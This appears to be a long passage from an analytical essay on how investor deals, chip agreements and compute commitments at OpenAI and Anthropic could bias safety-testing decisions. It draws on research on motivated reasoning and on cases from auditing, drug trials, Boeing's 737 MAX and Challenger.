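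On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would keep paying Microsoft the same share of its revenue until the end of 2030, up to an overall limit, and that these payments were now "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention the AGI clause. Willison infers from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applies, and The Verge reached the same conclusion. Under the published terms, a finding of AGI no longer shifts money between the two companies, though both still gain or lose if OpenAI's market value changes.

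### Google's and Amazon's money for Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangements depend on revenue and computing capacity. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reviews the 33 contracts and other documents that Anthropic filed with its prospectus on 26 October. One agreement lets Google tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic redacted.

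Revenue leaves much less room for judgement than AGI does, because accountants can check it. The contract therefore gives nobody at Anthropic a direct reason to misread a test for dangerous capabilities. But it can make a small amount of revenue unusually valuable. In a hypothetical case, Google owes a $5 billion tranche once Anthropic's quarterly revenue reaches $20 billion, and two weeks before the quarter ends, Anthropic is on course for $19.8 billion. A new model is finished, but the safety team wants those two weeks for more tests. Releasing the model now could bring in the missing $200 million and so trigger the $5 billion payment.

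The $5 billion would give Anthropic earlier access to money, not profit, because Google would expect shares or repayment in return. Earlier access could decide whether a company short of cash can pay its bills, but a company with plenty of cash could wait for the next quarter.

Amazon has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion in $5 billion tranches. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* reports that Anthropic must meet computing-capacity milestones to receive them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which draws on Amazon's quarterly report, describes a credit facility that opens as Amazon meets milestones for delivering capacity. A long pause in training might delay a tranche if Anthropic must meet the milestones, because it could reduce the capacity Anthropic needs. If Amazon must meet them, the money depends on how quickly Amazon builds data centres, and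 Anthropic's safety decisions would hardly affect it. The public contract does not show which account is right because Anthropic blacked out the capacity figures.

Amazon may also invest $20 billion in Anthropic, on top of the $13 billion it has put in since 2023. Mint calls this an option, which would leave the decision to Amazon. InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*, an investment firm's summary from before the public filing, says instead that the $20 billion depends on milestones.

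Broadcom supplies chips to Anthropic under an agreement effective from 31 March 2026. Anthropic can pay up to $42 billion of rent for the chips in notes, which are promises to pay later. According to Rijo, the notes normally carry 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter instead of collecting in cash. A $1 billion note left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion. If the note were issued during a "breach period" (the contract's term), the rate would be 13% and the debt would grow to about $1.9 billion.

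The notes make it easier to delay a release this year, because the rent does not use up cash. They also leave Anthropic with more debt to repay from future models' revenue.

### Chip suppliers that pay by the gigawatt

Some of OpenAI's chip deals reward it for using the supplier's hardware. In October 2025 the chipmaker AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each. OpenAI earns the right to buy them in instalments, which depend on AMD's share price and on OpenAI deploying up to six gigawatts of AMD chips. (A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) The companies planned to deploy the first gigawatt in the second half of 2026. If AMD's shares traded at $200, the full warrant would be worth about $32 billion.

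Two weeks before the AMD deal, Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages as OpenAI deployed each gigawatt of Nvidia's systems. Nvidia contributed $30 billion to OpenAI's February 2026 funding round. The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise lines up almost exactly* (2026) reports conditions on Amazon's share of that round but none on Nvidia's. It also reports that OpenAI planned to use five gigawatts of capacity on Nvidia's newest systems, three for running models and two for training them.

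If OpenAI held back one model for safety reasons, it could still install AMD's chips and use them to run models it has already released. But if it stopped training for a year, it might need fewer chips and earn its AMD shares later. This effect is indirect and probably much smaller than the effect of the bill for the chips.

### What Anthropic has promised to buy

The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic's prospectus, as amended on 2 November 2026, lists about $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months.

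Anthropic would find it hard to get out of much of its cloud spending. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists minimum commitments of $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as the suppliers deliver it. Their total is about $24 billion higher than in an earlier draft quoted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi). The Amazon contract runs until April 2036. Under it, Anthropic must pay any shortfall and can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the agreement.

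A less rigid contract, to rent computing from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, lets either side leave with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) recounts that Reuters saw an earlier confidential prospectus listing $518 billion of spending and found that about 80% of it could not be cancelled or was payable regardless of use. The two totals come from different dates and may count different things, so the 80% may not apply to the $895.4 billion.

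Anthropic has committed to spending billions on compute, but its customers can leave at any time. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) centres its account of the filing on this mismatch.

Delaying a new model would leave Anthropic with less revenue to pay for computing, but would not change its computing commitments, which come to about $17.2 billion over 90 days at the current rate. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $184 million a day. If a new model would have raised this by 20%, a three-month delay would cost about $3.4 billion in sales.

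Anthropic could afford that sum, though it is large. On 30 September, before its stock market listing, it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, and the lost sales would equal about 2.6% of that. The cash alone could cover commitments at the current rate for almost 23 months if Anthropic had no revenue and no other costs. The listing and a concurrent private share sale then raised another $107.3 billion, some of which went to existing shareholders who sold shares.

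The capacity would not necessarily sit idle during a delay either. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that customer demand has consistently exceeded the computing available. In the first half of 2026, less than a third of its spending on computing went to serving customers, and most of the rest went to training, research and its own use of Claude. If Anthropic paused a training run, it could probably use some of the freed chips to serve more customers with its existing models. That would recover part of the lost revenue, as long as customers still wanted those models.

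A longer pause would be much harder to afford. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year. If revenue stayed at that level, it would fall short of the cost of the deals by about $35 billion a year, and the cash Anthropic held in September would last less than four years even if it had no other costs. If half the revenue moved to competitors, the cash would last less than two years.

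The commitments therefore create little pressure against testing one model for another month, but far more against pausing the release of more capable models for a year or two, especially if competitors carry on. An executive might approve many short delays without much financial strain and still find it very hard to conclude that the whole plan is too dangerous.

OpenAI is in a similar position but has less of its own money. The Bloomberg article in The Straits Times puts its planned infrastructure spending at more than $1.4 trillion, compared with revenue of about $2 billion a month in March 2026. That total includes long contracts with cloud suppliers. As part of the February deal, Amazon announced that OpenAI would buy a further $100 billion of Amazon's cloud services over eight years, including about two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's own chips.

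### How much leverage investors and suppliers have

Some critics of the industry argue that investors and computing suppliers effectively control AI developers. Training the most advanced models costs so much that only a few companies can pay for it, and if a developer puts safety ahead of profit, these backers can take their money and chips to a competitor. On this view, a developer can keep its safety framework only as long as its backers tolerate it.

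The best-known evidence comes from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Microsoft offered to hire him and any colleagues who followed, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and the board reinstated him within days. Microsoft had no seat on the board, so the episode shows that a major supplier can have great influence without formal control. But the offer worked because the employees were willing to go, and many owned valuable stakes in the company. The board also hadn't presented the dismissal as a safety decision, and it might have kept more support if it had been defending a specific delay that it could explain.

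Anthropic's investors have little formal power. Mint reports that Amazon's stake cannot exceed 12% and that Amazon has no votes, no board seat and no right to send a board observer. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares, held mainly by business partners, that generally have no votes. A company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters, so an investor who disliked a safety delay could complain or sell but could not outvote the founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so the law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects.

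Suppliers have more practical influence. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through its relationships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also rent it computing capacity. If one of them stopped offering Claude, Anthropic could lose customers quickly. But the supplier would also put its own money at risk. Amazon and Google each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and each expects to receive more than $100 billion under its cloud contract. This makes a threat to drop Claude less than credible, at least in a dispute over a single model. A short delay in releasing a model also costs the suppliers little as long as Anthropic can still pay, because it must pay for the capacity even if it doesn't use it.

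OpenAI's dealings in 2026 also suggest that investors do not dictate its terms. Amazon negotiated conditions on $35 billion, then paid without waiting for them to be met. According to 聯合新聞網, Microsoft believed that the Amazon deal might breach its own contract with OpenAI and considered legal action. It instead accepted a new agreement that gave OpenAI more freedom to use other suppliers. In return, Microsoft got benefits including a licence that no longer depended on AGI. Still, backers who could easily replace OpenAI would probably have demanded better terms.

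Future funding is a more serious pressure. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI expects to spend $85 billion more than it takes in during 2028 and does not expect positive cash flow until 2030, according to IBTimes UK. Unless those forecasts are far too pessimistic, OpenAI will have to keep raising money, and new investors can refuse without breaking any contract. Executives who expect to need another $50 billion next year may avoid a long pause without anyone asking them to. This kind of influence barely shows up in the filings, so the lack of a formal veto is weak evidence that investors have no influence.

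Anthropic is less exposed for now because it has spent little of the money it raised. By 30 June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion, according to the filing figures thezvi quotes. Its founders could probably refuse an investor's demand to release a particular model and keep the company running for years. Most of the financial pressure on them comes from the $895.4 billion of purchases that Anthropic's own leaders chose to make, expecting revenue to keep growing quickly.

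## How can money bias a judgement that is meant to be honest?

A person who wants to reach a particular conclusion can often get there without lying to anyone, including herself. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. The wish for something to be true affects how a person gathers and weighs the evidence for it. The safety lead in the hypothetical biological weapons case owns 10,000 shares and has a week to decide whether a model gave volunteers "significant help", and the two graders disagree.

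Her preference can affect which evidence she looks for. If she hopes the model is below the threshold, she may reasonably ask whether the volunteers who did well with it had already studied biology. But she may not think to ask whether the others wrote poor prompts, which would mean the test understated the danger.

Money can also affect how hard she questions the evidence. The stricter grader's marks would keep the model off the market, so she rereads them line by line and finds a mistake. She accepts the lenient grader's marks without rereading them, although they may contain just as many mistakes.

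By Wednesday, the corrected results put the model just below the threshold, so she stops checking. If they had put it just above, she would have spent Thursday and Friday checking them again.

Finally, she has to interpret the word "significant". Suppose 10% of the volunteers succeeded without the model and 16% with it. The model is below the threshold if significant help means doubling the success rate, but it may be above it if significant help means any increase that would matter to a real attacker. The lead could defend either reading to a colleague, as she could each of her other choices, but her choices all make the same answer more likely.

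### Two readings of the same lawsuit

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) describes an experiment with 94 pairs of students, based on a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One student in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony and knew that they had the same information. Before negotiating a settlement, each student predicted what a Texas judge had awarded based on the same file, with a small bonus for accuracy. If the pair failed to settle, the judge's award determined the payment and both students lost money to legal costs.

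Among pairs who learned their roles before reading the file, the motorcyclists' predictions averaged about $18,600 higher than the drivers', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. Among pairs who learned their roles after reading it, the gap was about $6,900 and 6% failed to settle.

If the students had simply exaggerated as a bargaining tactic, the timing should have made little difference. Much of the bias seems to have entered while they were reading. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviewed this and related studies and concluded that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information. The result also matters for safety decisions because the students were predicting a number that already existed, as well as saying what they thought was fair.

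The finding has held up reasonably well. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and describes its results as "largely in line" with the original. In earlier experiments, *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) had students bargain under the threat of a strike that would cost both sides money, and the students' ideas of a fair outcome favoured their own side. Legal training does not seem to remove the bias. Stark and Milyavsky report that, in previous research, lawyers and law students were on average prone to it when they represented a client.

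### Paying people to be accurate

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) ran three experiments to test whether people drop their bias when they are paid to be accurate.

The first involved 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest American accounting firms. Each read five short cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer, and decided whether to approve the company's figures. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The company group approved 29% of the accounts, and the investor group 21%. If the role made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time. The auditors' own estimates of the correct figures also favoured the company, but that difference was not statistically significant.

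These auditors had unusual reasons to be careful. They had all recently moved from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

In the second experiment, advisers could earn money for accuracy. The 112 participants, recruited through local newspapers and on two university campuses in Pittsburgh, worked in groups of four, with a buyer and a seller negotiating over a company and an adviser for each. The advisers first gave their clients a report. Each then privately gave the experimenters an estimate of the company's true value, with instructions to be as impartial as possible. Advisers earned an extra $3 if their estimate was within $3 million of $14 million, the value set by a panel of accounting and finance professors. The sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average,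 and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

The advisers knew their roles had influenced them, but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuations by an average of $130,000, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. Inexperience may explain some of that gap, but it alone would not explain why sellers' advisers erred in the opposite direction. The advisers could also bet on their own accuracy, and those whose valuations were close to the experts' were no more likely to bet than the rest.

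The form of pay made no clear difference to these private valuations. Some advisers received a fixed $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped that the client would reward them with up to $10 of future business. Those on the fixed fee favoured their client even though they gained nothing by it. Moore and colleagues conclude that answering to someone with a stake in the result influenced the advisers more than money did. But the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay, because it split 56 advisers among six combinations of role and pay, about nine in each.

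In the third experiment, with another 112 people, every adviser received a fixed fee. Private valuations again differed by role, at $16.5 million for sellers' advisers and $11.3 million for buyers'. The researchers had expected advisers who got to know their clients personally to be more biased, but found no significant effect.

Moore and colleagues suggest that once people have argued for one side, the arguments for that side come to mind more easily. They also accept that the advisers may have wanted to stay consistent with what they had just told their clients. Either explanation would be a concern in an AI company. A safety lead who told the board in the spring that a model would be ready by the autumn may find it hard to judge the September test results impartially. Selling her shares would not change that, so company money can bias her through her role even if none of it reaches her.

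### Learning about the money first

In *Bribing the Self*, Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of personal payments more directly, in an experiment on financial advice. They asked advisers to recommend one of two investments to a client, and paid them a commission that depended on which one they recommended. Advisers who learned about the commission before evaluating the investments were more likely to give biased advice than those who learned about it afterwards.

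The commission was the same in both cases, so greed alone cannot explain the difference. An adviser who has already decided that the first investment is better must knowingly give bad advice to earn the commission on the second. One who hears about the commission first can look for merits in the second investment and recommend it sincerely. Gneezy and colleagues interpret the result as self-deception, which lets advisers take the money and still think of themselves as ethical. They also find that people can deceive themselves only up to a point.

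AI employees are nearly always in the same position as the advisers who knew about their incentive first. They learn about their shares when they accept the job, which may be years before they see the results of a particular test.

### A test that can be run again

Bias can also enter through the rules for repeating a test, even if everyone reads each result correctly. Suppose that a model is too dangerous to release without more safeguards, but the test for this is noisy, so the model has a 20% chance of passing any single run. When it fails, the team suspects a fault in the set-up and runs the test again, up to three times in all. As soon as the model passes, the team stops and keeps that result. The chance of at least one pass is:

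1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.488

The dangerous model therefore passes about 49% of the time, although no individual result is false. With up to ten runs, it would pass 89% of the time.

The table compares this rule with some others. It assumes that a safe model has a 90% chance of passing a single run.

| Rule | Dangerous model passes | Safe model passes |
|---|---|---|
| One run, and the result stands | 20% | 90% |
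| Up to three runs, stopping at the first pass | 49% | 99.9% |
| Three runs, at least two of them passes | 10% | 97% |
| Three runs, all of them passes | 0.8% | 73% |

Stopping at the first pass also makes a pass less informative. If the team at first thought the model was equally likely to be safe or dangerous, a pass on a single planned run should raise its confidence that the model is safe to 82%, but a pass under the three-run rule should raise it to only 67%. A reader who sees one pass and does not know about the rule will be too confident that the model is safe.

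These figures assume that the errors in each run are independent. If the same fault affects every run, repeating the test changes little, and the dangerous model's chance of passing stays closer to 20%. Teams have good reasons to repeat some tests, since software crashes and graders make mistakes. The bias arises because the team looks for faults only after a failure. Repeating the test becomes misconduct only if the team knows that the failing results were valid and hides them.

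### How a whole company can lean

Bias can also build up over years. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, use the term "moral seduction" for the way pressures on professionals to slant their conclusions gradually accumulate. They argue that most professionals do not notice this. Their main example is auditors, who depend on the companies they audit for their fees, yet typically feel that their decisions are justified and that outsiders exaggerate the problem.

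At an AI company, the process might begin with a model that raises volunteers' success rate by three percentage points, which the safety team reasonably puts down to chance. The next model raises it by five points, only slightly more than the team accepted last time. A year later the team accepts nine points. It would not have accepted nine at the start, but each change it approved along the way was small.

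Moral seduction theory was developed to explain accounting scandals after they had happened, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment. It does fit the advisers who underestimated their own bias. If the theory is right, outsiders can learn very little from an AI researcher's sincere statement that her shares do not affect her judgement, because she would probably say the same if they did.

A company can also become biased without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a safety team has 50 cautious members and 50 relaxed ones. Each year 30% of the cautious members resign in frustration, while 10% of the relaxed ones leave for ordinary reasons. If the company hires nobody new, after three years about 17 cautious members and 36 relaxed ones remain, so the cautious share has fallen from half of the team to less than a third. Resignations like Daniel Kokotajlo's from OpenAI could have this effect.

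Hiring can also bias a team's judgement. A job that pays largely in shares is most attractive to people who expect the company to do well, and they may also be more optimistic about its products. But people who worry about AI are more likely to apply for safety jobs, and unvested shares may persuade a cautious employee to stay. The overall effect could therefore be to make a team more optimistic or more cautious, and it could differ between companies.

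Money also affects which questions get staff and time. A test that must be finished before a launch has a deadline and an executive asking about it every week. There may be nobody waiting for a study of whether a model becomes less reliable after months of use, and the study's most likely effect on the business is a delay. If the company assigns nine researchers to the launch tests and one to the long study, all ten can do honest work and the company will still know much less about problems that take months to appear.

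Outside evaluators can face the same problem. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that AI developers have restricted evaluators' access to details of their models and demanded results on extremely short deadlines. An evaluator who owns no shares in the company and has no wish to please it can still miss a danger that takes a month to find if she has only a week.

### From students to safety teams

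Most of these experiments used students or other volunteers, and often only a few dollars depended on the answer. A safety lead may have hundreds of thousands of dollars at stake, and a founder may have billions. Larger sums could strengthen the wish for a particular answer, but people with more to lose may also take more care to get the answer right. The experiments did not vary the stakes over anything like this range, so they cannot show which effect would be larger.

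Participants in the 2010 experiments could not be punished for fraud, which Moore and colleagues consider perhaps the most serious limit on applying their results to real professionals. Some researchers think the threat of lawsuits is enough to keep auditors honest. Moore and colleagues doubt that this threat would happen to cancel out the pressure towards bias, because the pressure tends to be immediate while the penalties are distant and uncertain. Their argument seems at least as strong for AI, where a launch may be a week away and a catastrophe may never happen.

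Expertise gives less protection against bias than one might hope. Among the 139 auditors, who had five years' experience on average, neither age nor experience affected the results. Carnegie Mellon University describes research by Loewenstein and others that found motivated bias in how doctors judged conflict-of-interest policies for their own profession, and a similar but stronger pattern among financial planners. But the auditors were judging hypothetical cases, which the researchers had chosen because they had no clear answer. There is less room for bias when a model fails a dangerous-capability test by a wide margin, so bias probably affects safety decisions mainly in borderline cases.

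The experiments also measured the conclusions people reached alone, whereas safety teams discuss their results and review one another's work. A colleague who wants a different answer may find the mistake that the safety lead missed in the lenient grader's marks, but one who holds the same shares and faces the same launch date has less reason to look for it.

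## What do other industries show about paid judgements of safety?

Companies have paid people for decades to judge whether a factory, a drug or a machine is safe enough. The strongest evidence on how pay affects these judgements comes from a field experiment with pollution auditors in India. Studies of executives' share schedules and of drug trials provide weaker evidence because nobody assigned the incentives at random. The Boeing 737 MAX and the space shuttle Challenger provide weaker evidence still, since each is a single case.

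### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must submit an environmental audit every year. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a more lenient one next time. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers and the state regulator changed this system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random.

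The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

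The other plants carried on as before. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than a full set of measurements would normally cost, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also made surprise visits to a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with an independent measurement.

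The legal limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the old system placed 73% of plants just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but the engineers found only 19% of plants in that range. Auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit, while the engineers found 59%. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the law.

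The engineers' readings did not cluster just under the limit as the other readings did. Clustering alone does not prove dishonesty, because plants might clean up only as much as the law requires, but then the engineers' readings would have clustered there too.

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and these firms also reported more violations at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore can't be explained by the more honest firms volunteering for the experiment.

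The plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was lower by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution. It was concentrated among the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator rarely took severe action against a plant slightly over the limit, but usually threatened to close plants at more than ten times the limit or cut off their power. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a plant expected someone to act on them. The size of the average fall is less certain, because capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

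The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible for it at the same time.

Much of what the engineers uncovered also looks like misconduct, since an auditor who invents a reading knows that he has not taken it. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that financial incentives can corrupt a safety report, but much weaker evidence that they bias honest people without their noticing. The auditors did not need shares in the factories to have a conflict of interest, because they depended on the factories for their next contract. Gujarat could already revoke the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports, and it barred firms from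 auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but the false reports continued.

### Executives whose shares are about to vest

*Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) uses the amount of executives' equity due to vest in each quarter as a natural experiment of sorts. Companies mostly set vesting dates several years earlier, so the dates are unlikely to reflect what the company is facing at the time. Comparing executives by how many shares they sell would reveal little, because a chief executive who expects bad news might both sell shares and cut investment for that reason.

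The researchers studied 26,724 quarters of data on chief executives of American companies, using pay records from 2006 to 2010. When more of an executive's equity was vesting, she sold more shares and her company's investment grew more slowly. A one-standard-deviation increase in vesting equity was associated with a fall in investment growth equal to 0.2% of the company's assets per year, or about 11% of the average investment rate. For the median company, this was $1.8 million a year.

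Cutting research spending raises profits immediately, while the loss of discoveries may go unnoticed for years. In the same quarters, the executives' companies were also more likely to announce good news about expected profits. Such announcements raised the share price by 2.5% on average, and executives sold about $958,000 of shares in the 20 trading days after one. Multiplying the two gives an average gain of about $24,000. The executives may have benefited in other ways too, but the figure is some evidence that a sum need not be enormous to affect senior people.

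A less worrying explanation could be that executives were cutting wasteful projects, or that boards had scheduled shares to vest when they expected fewer good opportunities. Edmans and colleagues found that the pattern remained when they counted only equity granted at least two years earlier, which boards would have struggled to time so precisely. They also found no sign in sales or operating costs of a wider efficiency drive. The cuts were larger at companies with fewer big shareholders, the investors with the most reason to look beyond a single quarter's profits.

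Investment partly recovered over the next three quarters, so some executives may have delayed projects rather than abandoned them. Edmans later acknowledged in *The long term consequences of short term incentives* (2019) that even if incentives cause an action, it is difficult to show that the action destroys long-term value. The study is good evidence that vesting dates affect decisions, but not that those decisions were bad.

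The study also looked at investment decisions, not safety decisions in the sense used here. Safety testing is similar, though, in that the company pays now and the main benefit is preventing harm later. If the result carries over, an AI executive's next vesting or selling date may matter more than how much equity she holds. In this study, the amount of unvested equity showed no clear relationship with investment, and the amount of vested equity showed at most a weak one.

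### Drug trials paid for by the manufacturer

Medical researchers have spent decades comparing studies paid for by manufacturers with studies paid for by others. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and others, brought together 75 papers that made this comparison for drugs and medical devices. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

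The table gives the main results as relative risks. A relative risk of 1.27 means that something happened 1.27 times as often in company-sponsored studies as in the others. The range in the third column shows the uncertainty. If the range includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference.

| What the studies reported | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval | Quality of the evidence, as graded in the review |
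|---|---|---|---|
| The product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | Moderate |
| Results on harm that favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | Very low |
| Overall conclusions that favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | Low |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored studies would too. The result on harm is the most relevant to safety, but it comes from only four papers and is too uncertain to support any conclusion.

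The company-sponsored studies were no worse than the others by the usual measures. Reviewers of medical trials check, among other things, whether patients were divided at random, whether too many dropped out, and whether patients and doctors knew who was receiving the drug. Cochrane found no difference on most of these points, and company-sponsored studies did better on the last one.

These checks cover how fairly a trial answers its question, but a company can also choose a question that favours its product. Suppose a manufacturer compares a high dose of its own drug with a low dose of a competitor's. It assigns patients at random, doesn't tell anyone who is getting which drug, and publishes every result. The trial would do well on the checklist but reveal little about which drug is better. *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research* describes work by Rochon and others, who found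 that when the doses in a trial were not equivalent, the sponsor's drug was usually given at the higher dose. *Recommendations for a uniform assessment of publication bias related to funding source* adds that the timing of comparisons, the way researchers classify medical events, and the choice of which analyses to report can also bias results.

Companies can also interpret a fair result too favourably. In the Cochrane review, conclusions matched results less often in company-sponsored studies than in other studies (relative risk 0.83).

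Companies have good reason to pay for trials of drugs they expect to succeed, so their trials may succeed more often than average even without bias. This could explain some of the gap. Trials that directly compare two companies' drugs help to separate this explanation from bias. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined trials of statins, which lower cholesterol, and found that the main factor associated with a trial's result was who had paid for it. If two companies' trials each favour the sponsor's own drug over the other's, the companies cannot both have picked the better drug, but each could have chosen patients or doses that suited its own.

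Funding also seems to matter when a company pays only part of the cost. *Randomised trials in context* describes Bourgeois, Murthy and Mandl's analysis of 546 registered trials. Results were favourable in 85% of industry-sponsored trials and 50% of government-sponsored ones. Among trials with non-profit sponsors, the figure was 85% if a company had contributed and 62% if none had. However, companies may have chosen to contribute to the more promising trials.

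Other studies have found little or no effect. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates*, a 2023 analysis of cardiovascular trials, found that industry involvement was not associated with larger estimated benefits. But 88% of those trials had industry funding, and the paper acknowledges that the remaining 12% may have been too few to reveal a difference. *Spin reporting is common in pilot and feasibility trials* cites a meta-analysis by Chiu and others that found no clear excess of misleadingly positive writing in industry-sponsored research (relative risk 1.08, range 0.87 to 1.34). Taken together, the medical evidence supports the view that sponsored studies moderately favour the sponsor's product on average, but an unknown part of this difference comes from sponsors choosing promising drugs to test.

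An AI developer has similar choices when it designs a test. In the hypothetical biological weapons test, the model will seem to add less if the volunteers without it may use the internet and ask an expert than if they have only a textbook. Either comparison could be reasonable, and a reviewer who checked only whether the developer had divided the volunteers at random would find nothing wrong.

### Boeing's promise to Southwest

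In December 2011, Southwest Airlines placed a firm order for 150 of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft. Boeing promised to cut the price by $1 million per aircraft if pilots of the older 737 needed simulator training to fly the MAX. On the first order alone, that could have cost Boeing $150 million. The terms became widely known through *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the US House transportation committee.

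The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. Boeing staff noted at a June 2013 meeting that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more demanding certification and training, according to minutes described in the House report. They planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic.

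In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to work at lower speeds, and its chief technical pilot asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave the system out of the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed and allowed pilots to switch to the MAX after a computer course. Two MAXs crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false reading from a single sensor had set off MCAS. In January 2020 Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

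The report proves that Boeing had a large financial interest in a particular safety judgement, and that some staff considered the effect on training when they decided how to describe MCAS. It is much harder to show that the Southwest clause caused any one decision. Boeing might well have made the same choices without the clause, because simulator training would have been expensive for every airline and would have made the MAX less attractive compared with its Airbus rival.

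The case also goes beyond unconscious bias. In January 2021, Boeing admitted in a settlement with the US Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in March 2022. The company's admission is good evidence of misconduct, but not of what any individual thought about the $1 million.

The FAA delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Whatever anyone's motives, these employees had to judge the product on the public's behalf while the company selling it controlled their careers. In an internal survey from 2016 that the committee obtained, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure.

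### Challenger and the contract that may not explain it

Morton Thiokol made the solid rocket motors that helped lift the space shuttle. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in each motor to keep hot gas from escaping. On the evening of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning, because the forecast was far below 53°F, the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. NASA managers objected strongly. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, in which one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then reversed its advice. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

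The presidential commission on the accident concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position "in order to accommodate a major customer". Thiokol was negotiating its next contract with NASA at the time, and NASA had been looking into a second supplier.

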